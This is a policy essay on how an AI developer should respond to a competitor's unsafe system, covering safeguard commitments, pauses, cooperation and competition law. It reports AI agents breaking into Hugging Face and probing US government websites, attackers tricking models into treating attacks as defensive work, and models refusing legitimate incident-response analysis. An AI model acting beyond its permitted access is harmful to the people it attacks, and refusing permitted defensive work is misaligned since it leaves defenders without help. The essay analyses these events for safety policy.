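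The promise also fails if companies underestimate each other's safeguards, which is likely because they keep some of them secret. Suppose two companies each block 80% of attacks, but each estimates from the safeguards it can see that the other blocks only 60%. Each lowers its own rate to 65%, believing that it still blocks more than the other. If the hidden safeguards stay the same, each now estimates that the other blocks 45%, and both drop to 50%. Each company's rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, although neither thinks it has broken its promise. Sharing evidence could stop this, but only if a company includes its hidden safeguards and shares the evidence before its rival lowers its own safeguards.

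Other industries use comparisons differently. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This tends to raise standards because it compares new systems with good ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

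A minimum safety standard that stays fixed when one company falls below it would work better than a promise to be safer than the least safe company. OpenAI has argued that technical work inside individual companies will not be enough, and has called for shared standards, including on when to slow down or stop. Until such standards exist, the developer can set and publish its own minimum.

### Legal liability

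A company that lowers its safeguards may also find it harder to defend itself in court. Companies sued over an injury often argue that they could not have foreseen it. That argument is much weaker if the company had identified the danger, introduced a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none.

The company might argue instead that the harm would have happened anyway. Courts often ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct, and an attacker with access to two chatbots that would help could have used either. Williams and colleagues answer with the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without its mine, because the other four were enough. If courts accepted this argument from every company,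 nobody would be responsible. Some jurisdictions therefore hold each company liable.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply when several AI models contribute to one person's injury, for example by producing sexual images of that person without consent. The risk exists in principle, but the example is an analogy, and courts treat such cases differently from place to place.

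OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly if it lowers its safeguards, but that announcement would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued. This may discourage OpenAI from using the clause, which would be good for safety. It may also encourage a company to make the same change quietly.

### The companies' best reply

Strict safeguards can make a system more expensive to run and less useful. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and filters can block legitimate work. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed standards could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If customers switch to the competitor as a result, the developer's caution could leave the public less safe.

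The chatbot example shows when this reply works. If overly strict filters drive 20 million of the developer's users to the competitor, total injuries rise from 600 to 680 a year. If slightly looser filters would keep those users but raise the developer's own rate from 1 to 1.5 per million, the total would be 650. The looser filters are better for the public, but only while the developer's rate stays below 1.8 per million, which is still far less than the competitor's 5.

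So the reply can justify a modest change to a filter that drives away many users, but not lowering safeguards to the competitor's level. It also depends on how many users would leave, which a sales department can easily overestimate. Strong safeguards can also win business. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation.

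The developer can often make a safeguard less burdensome without removing it for everyone. It can retrain a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, or give verified security researchers more access than anonymous users. OpenAI's framework includes such "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards.

The exception is easiest to defend for the security of a model's weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the developer's, so the strictest protection may be a waste of money. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording covers this kind of case. The EU's code of practice also appears to let companies compare their security risks with those of open models, according to Williams and colleagues, though it is less clear whether they can do the same for safety risks. The developer would still need to check that its model has no dangerous abilities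 that the public one lacks.

If the developer lowers a safeguard, it should commit to restoring it when the competitor's system improves. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's 2024–25 version requires this, so a temporary lapse by one company could permanently weaken protections at several others. The developer would also be in a poor position to keep pressing the competitor to fix its system if it had used the same flaw to justify weakening its own safeguards.

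## Should it pause its own work?

The developer should pause its own work if its systems may share the competitor's fault, or if it can't yet make its next model safe. It shouldn't expect the pause to protect people from the competitor's system, which will still be in use.

### Three kinds of pause

A pause can be unilateral, conditional or coordinated. A conditional pause might apply only if competitors stop too, or only while the developer is ahead of them. In a coordinated pause, several companies stop on the same terms, by agreement or because a law requires it.

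The effect also depends on what the developer stops. If it stops training new models, its existing products stay on sale and today's risks don't change. If it withdraws a product, people who used it may switch to the competitor's. In the earlier example, the two companies' chatbots together injure 600 people a year. If the developer withdraws its safer one and half of its 100 million users switch to the competitor's, the total rises to 750. Withdrawing the chatbot would reduce injuries only if fewer than one in five users switched.

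Shutting down the developer's own system does more to reduce the risk of loss of control. If its system and the competitor's are equally likely to cause a disaster, the shutdown roughly halves the combined risk, but the risk from the competitor's system remains.

A unilateral pause can still help indirectly. It frees engineers to look for the same fault in the developer's own models. It also makes the developer's warning about its competitor easier to believe, because a company that gives up revenue looks less like it is attacking a rival for profit.

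A conditional offer to pause can work only if the competitor would prefer to slow down. A coordinated pause can take the competitor's system out of use only if the competitor joins or the law compels it to, and if the terms cover systems already on the market. The 2026 proposals mostly concern models that companies have not yet trained or released.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic made a unilateral promise to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but added the clause on lowering safeguards when a rival's were weaker.

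Version 3.0 ended the unilateral promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models existed by the time researchers finished them.
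- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would move other companies and governments to act. US policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements that one company can't meet.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

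Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful company paused, it would let the least careful ones set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

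The old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. It still constrained Anthropic somewhat, since Anthropic could drop it only in public. A unilateral promise is most useful when a rival is careless, because there is much less need for one company to stop if every company has strong safeguards.

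### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic replaced the promise with three conditional ones in Appendix A of the policy. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if, for example, they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

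The other way is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. That means two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, they would have to give an 81-fold improvement instead.

The table sets out the three scenarios in version 3.4, with a fourth situation that the appendix leaves out.

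| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic leads.** It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| **Competitors have strong safeguards.** It has strong evidence of this for every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it does |
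| **A competitor has a better safeguard**, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No |
| **A competitor near the frontier has weak safeguards** (not in the appendix) | Nothing specific | No |

A developer that believes a competitor has deployed an unsafe system is in the fourth situation. Anthropic could also move from the first situation into the fourth. Suppose it is four months ahead of a careless competitor and needs six months to show that its model is safe. If the competitor catches up after four months, Anthropic's promise to delay lapses with two months of that work left.

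Since version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic's policy has included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. The statement expresses an intention but sets no test for when Anthropic would act on it.

Anthropic's firmer obligations are to explain its decisions. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because other companies' systems pose risks anyway, it must report how its safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

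Another developer could fill the gap in its own policy by promising that if a competitor deploys a highly capable model with weak safeguards, it will keep its own safeguards in place and delay any of its models that might have the same fault.

### What Anthropic did after meeting its threshold

On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as its current policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that this particular model did not meet the threshold.

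Appendix A may therefore already matter, because its first scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. Anthropic does not appear to have announced which scenario it is in, but probably neither of the two that require a delay applies. Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and with a gap that small, it is hard to show that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would also be hard to find strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained catastrophic risk, given the break-ins by several companies' agents in 2026.

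Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next models by moving pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

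*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident caused Anthropic's training delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei, the CEO, presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants. The delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But outsiders could not have made Anthropic stick to the delay, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't count on another delay.

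### OpenAI stopped training twice

OpenAI paused in 2026 because of faults in its own systems. The first pause came in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models for deployment. This kind of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

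OpenAI used the slowdown to overhaul its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that it also shifted resources towards safety.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when "confident" it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. The agents' behaviour dated from the summer, so the second pause doesn't show that the repairs made during the first had failed.

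A leading company can evidently manage a short pause, since OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra in use by November. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a competitor's agents could pause in the same way, stopping the training runs that might produce the same fault while continuing the smaller tests to look for it. It should improve on OpenAI's condition for restarting, because outsiders can't check whether a company is confident. A better condition would be for an outside evaluator to run 1,000 tests of the new containment and find no escapes.

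### How a coordinated pause would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in which one company's failed test leads several to stop. It has five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers, or evaluators acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause.** Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. If a model can guide a novice through making a virus, for example, the developer might stop training it further and cancel its release.
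3. **Notify.** The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work of their own. In the example, they might stop training models with similar biological skills but carry on with a translation tool.
4. **Analyse and protect.** Researchers study the capability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
5. **Resume.** Each developer restarts the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

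Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In another, companies agree in advance to pause under set conditions. A third adds a single auditor that tests every participant's models. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The scheme makes it easier for a company to be honest about a dangerous capability, because it knows its rivals will stop as well. But the voluntary version relies on the competitor to test its own model and admit that the model failed. A competitor that has already released the model has probably decided that it passed. The auditor would help, since the developer could send its evidence to someone with access to both companies' models. The auditor would also make it harder for a company that has fallen behind to raise a false alarm and catch up during the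 pause.

Trust is a problem even if every company agrees to pause. If a developer thinks each of three rivals has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three do is only about 73%. The companies would also have to make sure their agreement didn't break competition law.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI argued the same week that no single company or interest group should decide the pace, and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

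The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* listed what such a pause would need: a way for companies to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds, and a body with the standing to call it. None of these existed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call for a pause was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead."

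Anthropic has since accepted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. If the same evaluators worked inside every leading company, they could do much of the auditor's job.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice acted together to stop dangerous work. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours.

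Scientists in the United States and abroad largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and ended the moratorium, which had lasted about seven months. They replaced it with rules that matched containment to the risk of each experiment and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow.

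The other pause was in research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to such work.

They extended the halt while governments and the World Health Organization considered safety rules, and it lasted just over a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had decided on the conditions for such work. Scientists in the United States, or with US funding, had to wait for the American rules, which came out the next month.

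The H5N1 pause began after the two teams had made their viruses, and both teams published their methods in 2012. The pause delayed further experiments but could not undo the finished ones. Similarly, a pause in AI training would not take the competitor's deployed system out of use.

Several things helped these pauses hold. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. The scientists gave up only a few kinds of experiment and could carry on with other research. They also relied on the same sources for money and recognition, so a scientist who defied colleagues risked losing grants and having trouble publishing. The NIH had funded both H5N1 teams. In October 2014 the US government used its control over funding directly, stopping new funding for some experiments that could make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017.

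The recombinant DNA rules soon came under commercial pressure. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other teams to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. Peer pressure also failed to stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies in 2018.

Few companies can build frontier AI models, so the AI industry resembles these communities in size. But its companies compete for customers, keep most of their research secret, and raise money from different investors, so no single funder can tell them all to stop. A government could take that role by attaching safety conditions to its contracts or to the licence to sell a model.

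### The campaign for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. They wanted the government to help create tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), but they did not demand an immediate pause.

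Their employers moved towards the same position on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei had published his first essay on the subject that day, distinguishing pacing from halting. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are safe.

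He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time because models were too weak to show the dangers researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

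Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. According to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. If a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected its measures to cost much.

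David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture against the plan, because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't. Safety advocates reply, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. Applying the plan only to models above a computing threshold would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would leave out the small models that worry safety advocates.

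*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and so encourages others to race as well. Mowshowitz calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. If that is right, a developer could take a longer pause than Anthropic's without losing all its influence.

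The US government has shown little interest in enforcing a slowdown. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and by early December there were still no new laws. Anthropic plans to publish a further policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

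Even if Congress adopted Amodei's plan, the waiting period would not affect a model already on the market. The embedded evaluators would be more useful to a developer worried about such a model, because they could examine the competitor's monitoring and training records, which the developer can't see.

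## Should it help the competitor make the system safer?

The developer should offer help when it has a fix that makes the competitor's system safer without making it much more capable. It gives up far less by offering help than by pausing, and it can send the offer with its private warning. But the offer only helps if the competitor accepts it, and some kinds of help would also let a careless company move faster.

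### What each kind of help gives away

| Help, from cheapest to most costly | What the competitor gains in safety | What it gains in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Methods it can adopt without asking anyone | Sometimes a lot, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product |
| Sharing tests and filters | A quick way to find and block a known fault | Usually little |
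| Lending staff or computing power | Expert repair of its training, containment or monitoring | Potentially a lot, because know-how and chips are useful for almost anything |
| Ceasing to compete and assisting | Less pressure to hurry, and all of the above | The most, since a former rival now works for it |

Published safety research reaches the competitor even if the two companies aren't speaking, but it can also make AI models much more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The method later helped turn such models into ChatGPT.

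Tests and filters are more specific forms of help. Meta and OpenAI have both released filter models that anyone can download and put in front of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the economic reason for sharing them, which is that companies are less tempted to skip precautions that cost less. Suppose a filter would cost the competitor $10 million to build and save it $4 million in lawsuits. The competitor won't build one, but it may well install a free copy that costs $1 million to adapt. A free copy won't persuade a competitor that objects to filters because they annoy its customers.

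A safer product may also attract more users. In the earlier example, the competitor's chatbot injures 500 of its 100 million users a year. If the developer's filter halves the injury rate and the chatbot then gains 50 million people who had never used a chatbot, injuries still fall to 375. Injuries would return to 500 only if the number of users doubled.

Staff and computing power are harder to confine to safety. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that shared computing power would speed up safety tests and support smaller companies that might otherwise neglect testing. But if the competitor uses 1,000 chips for safety tests and 9,000 for training, and the developer lends it 1,000 more for testing, the competitor can move its own 1,000 to training. Its training capacity then grows by 11% while its testing capacity stays the same. The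 developer can avoid this by running the tests on its own computers and handing over the results.

Engineers lent to the competitor would learn its secrets and might reveal the developer's. They should therefore work on one specific fault for a fixed period, and the companies' lawyers should first check that competition law allows the arrangement.

Some AI developers already cooperate directly on safety. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with its two main rivals on safety for several weeks. These companies largely agree about the danger. OpenAI treated SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, differently after SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the end date. OpenAI's *Our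 decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. A developer with the same doubts about a competitor should give only help that it wouldn't mind seeing misused, such as a filter.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the most generous offer of help in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It made the commitment because it worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions.

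The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It doesn't define "value-aligned" or specify who estimates the chance of success. OpenAI could therefore avoid keeping the promise by disputing the forecast or the other project's values. It does not appear to have ever invoked the clause.

OpenAI's promise to help a competitor was meant for two careful projects that might each cut corners for fear of losing to the other. If one gives way, the other can take its time. A competitor that has deployed a system OpenAI believes is unsafe would not count as "safety-conscious", so OpenAI would have no obligation under the promise to help it. That exclusion makes sense because OpenAI's staff and computing power could bring a careless project to AGI sooner. They might also make the project safer,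 but only if its managers took OpenAI's advice.

It is unclear whether the promise to step aside in OpenAI's Charter still stands, so a competitor would be unwise to rely on it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new operating principles for OpenAI on 26 April, and Euronews (2026) reported that they don't mention stepping aside. They don't withdraw the promise either, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

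The new principles do cover careless competitors, but more weakly. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't limit this to safety-conscious projects, but it is only a prediction. He doesn't say what would trigger this cooperation or promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

A more useful clause for this situation would commit the developer to giving a specific fix to any competitor, however careless, that agrees to install it and let an outside evaluator check the result. The developer would keep competing in the meantime.

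### How DNA companies screen orders

Companies that make DNA to order have long had to deal with careless competitors. Researchers send them a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA by post. Someone could misuse the service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, so several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure:

1. Software compares each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
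2. A specialist examines any match, since many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. If doubts remain, it refuses the order and can alert the authorities.

The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse can try the remaining companies, some of which don't screen orders. Companies that don't screen save the cost of specialists and can fill the orders their rivals turn away. An attacker needs only one willing seller, so protection is limited even when the great majority of companies are careful.

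Screening can also fail at companies that do it. In a test run with the FBI's knowledge, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an organisation order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the providers had shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and a seller may reasonably trust an established customer, but the result suggests that having a screening procedure doesn't prove it works, and the same is true of AI companies' safeguards.

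Microsoft researchers helped repair such a weakness after finding dangerous sequences that several screening programs often missed. They told the programs' makers privately and worked with them on a fix before publishing in October 2025. After the upgrade, the programs caught on average about 97% of the test sequences most likely to be dangerous. The researchers restricted access to the most sensitive data so that other scientists could check the work without showing attackers how to evade screening.

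Free tools now reduce the cost of screening. The non-profit IBBIS offers an open-source program called the Common Mechanism, and the SecureDNA foundation offers a service designed to keep customers' orders confidential. A company that uses them still has to pay people to examine the matches, and it loses the revenue from orders it refuses.

Governments have tried to get the remaining sellers to screen. A US framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory for sellers in the EU. A funding rule cuts careless sellers off from government-funded customers but leaves them free to supply everyone else, while a legal duty covers every sale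 within its territory.

An AI developer could copy this combination by giving its filter away and asking large customers to buy only from companies that use it or something equally good. A competitor could then comply without paying to develop its own filter, and would risk losing those customers if it refused.

### When rivals rescued a hedge fund

In 1998 a group of competing banks rescued Long-Term Capital Management, a reckless hedge fund, because its collapse would have hurt them too. The fund made large bets with borrowed money. It began the year with about $4.7 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion in assets. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August, the fund's losses grew, and by late September it had less than $1 billion of capital left.

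The Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the fund's main lenders and trading partners to its offices but put in no money itself. On 23 September, 14 of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. Eleven contributed $300 million each, and Société Générale, Lehman Brothers and Paribas paid $325 million between them. Crédit Agricole and Bear Stearns, which processed the fund's trades, refused to contribute.

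The fund had received another offer that day. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer AIG and Goldman Sachs proposed to buy it for $250 million and add almost $4 billion in capital. The fund's manager, John Meriwether, said he could not accept on the terms offered, and the proposal lapsed. Managers may turn down help that would take away their control, even when their firm is close to collapse.

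Self-interest was enough to persuade the 14 firms. Some expected to lose between $300 million and $500 million each if the fund failed and everyone rushed to sell the same assets. A contribution of $300 million bought a stake that might recover its value, and the firms got their money back with a small profit when they wound up the fund. Each would have done better still by letting the others pay for the rescue, as Bear Stearns did. The Fed's meeting made that harder, because every firm could see who was refusing.

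Critics objected that firms have less reason to be careful if they expect rivals to rescue them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the rescue but conceded that the Fed's involvement might have created some moral hazard. The terms of the rescue limited that hazard, since the original owners kept only 10% of the fund and the rescuers took control of its decisions.

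AI companies usually have less reason to rescue each other. If the competitor's chatbot injures its users, the developer may gain customers. But if a failure would hurt the whole industry, the incentives are closer to those of 1998. This could happen if escaped agents attacked other AI companies or a disaster led governments to restrict every model. The nuclear industry faced such a danger after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It set up and funded a private body, INPO, that evaluates power plants and shares the results among their operators. OpenAI cites this response as an example of cooperation.

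The developer should likewise set conditions for expensive help. It might repair the competitor's monitoring only if the competitor suspends the affected agents, gives an outside evaluator access and pays for any second repair. It shouldn't insist on conditions for a simple filter that would protect people immediately, because negotiating them could take longer than the fix.

### When the developer's own restrictions block help

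A developer's safeguards may block help that the developer is willing to give. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the material to leading American models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

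Forlini later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work. The stricter cyber filter that Anthropic gave Fable 5 after Amazon's report can't fully explain the refusals, since Opus refused too.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers, so the attack data, including stolen passwords and access keys, never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

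People drew different lessons from this. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wanted defenders everywhere to have powerful models without restrictions. The company was more cautious in its incident report, where it stated that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

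Removing the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that in recent attacks, hackers tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work. It quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, who wanted companies to control who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing the models, so developers may not be free to decide this alone.

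OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun using open models to contain the intrusion by the time the two companies' teams made contact.

Anthropic has since made this kind of access easier to get. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for vetted security professionals, while the company's generally available models still block most cyber work. Anthropic says the Defense Access level covers incident response and malware analysis, and independent researchers can apply for it too.

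A developer that wants to help a competitor in an emergency should therefore vet the competitor's security team beforehand and give it the name of someone who can lift a mistaken block within an hour. The competitor may still refuse to send its logs to a rival's servers, since they could contain passwords and trade secrets. In that case, the competitor could analyse the attack on its own computers with a smaller model that the developer has prepared for this purpose, after checking that it would be little use to an attacker if it leaked.

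## Does competition law let developers act together?

Competition law lets developers share most safety information, but they take a serious legal risk if they jointly boycott an unsafe competitor or agree to pause. The main rules cover agreements between companies, so a developer that acts alone has much more freedom. For example, OpenAI could generally decide by itself to stop supplying Cursor, but it would take a greater legal risk if it first agreed with Anthropic and Google that all three would stop.

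### What the law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Three kinds of conduct matter most for AI safety:

- **Restricting output:** rivals agree to produce less, release later or hold back an improvement.
- **Refusing to deal, as a group:** companies agree not to supply or buy from someone. Lawyers also call this a group boycott.
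- **Exchanging sensitive commercial information:** rivals tell each other their future prices, release dates or plans for particular customers.

An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. If the developer's warning convinces the competitor to withdraw its system, the competitor has made its own decision. If the competitor withdraws it in return for the developer's promise to delay a new model, the two have traded restrictions on output.

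The penalties for breaking competition law are heavy. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, the Justice Department can prosecute executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose 10 million people subscribe to a chatbot, and a court finds that an illegal agreement to slow development cost each of them $12. Their losses would total $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million.

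### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

US courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Price fixing, dividing up customers and simple limits on output usually belong in this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

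EU law similarly distinguishes between restrictions "by object" and "by effect", but companies can in principle justify either kind. To do so, they must show that their agreement brings progress or better products, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is necessary, and that substantial competition remains.

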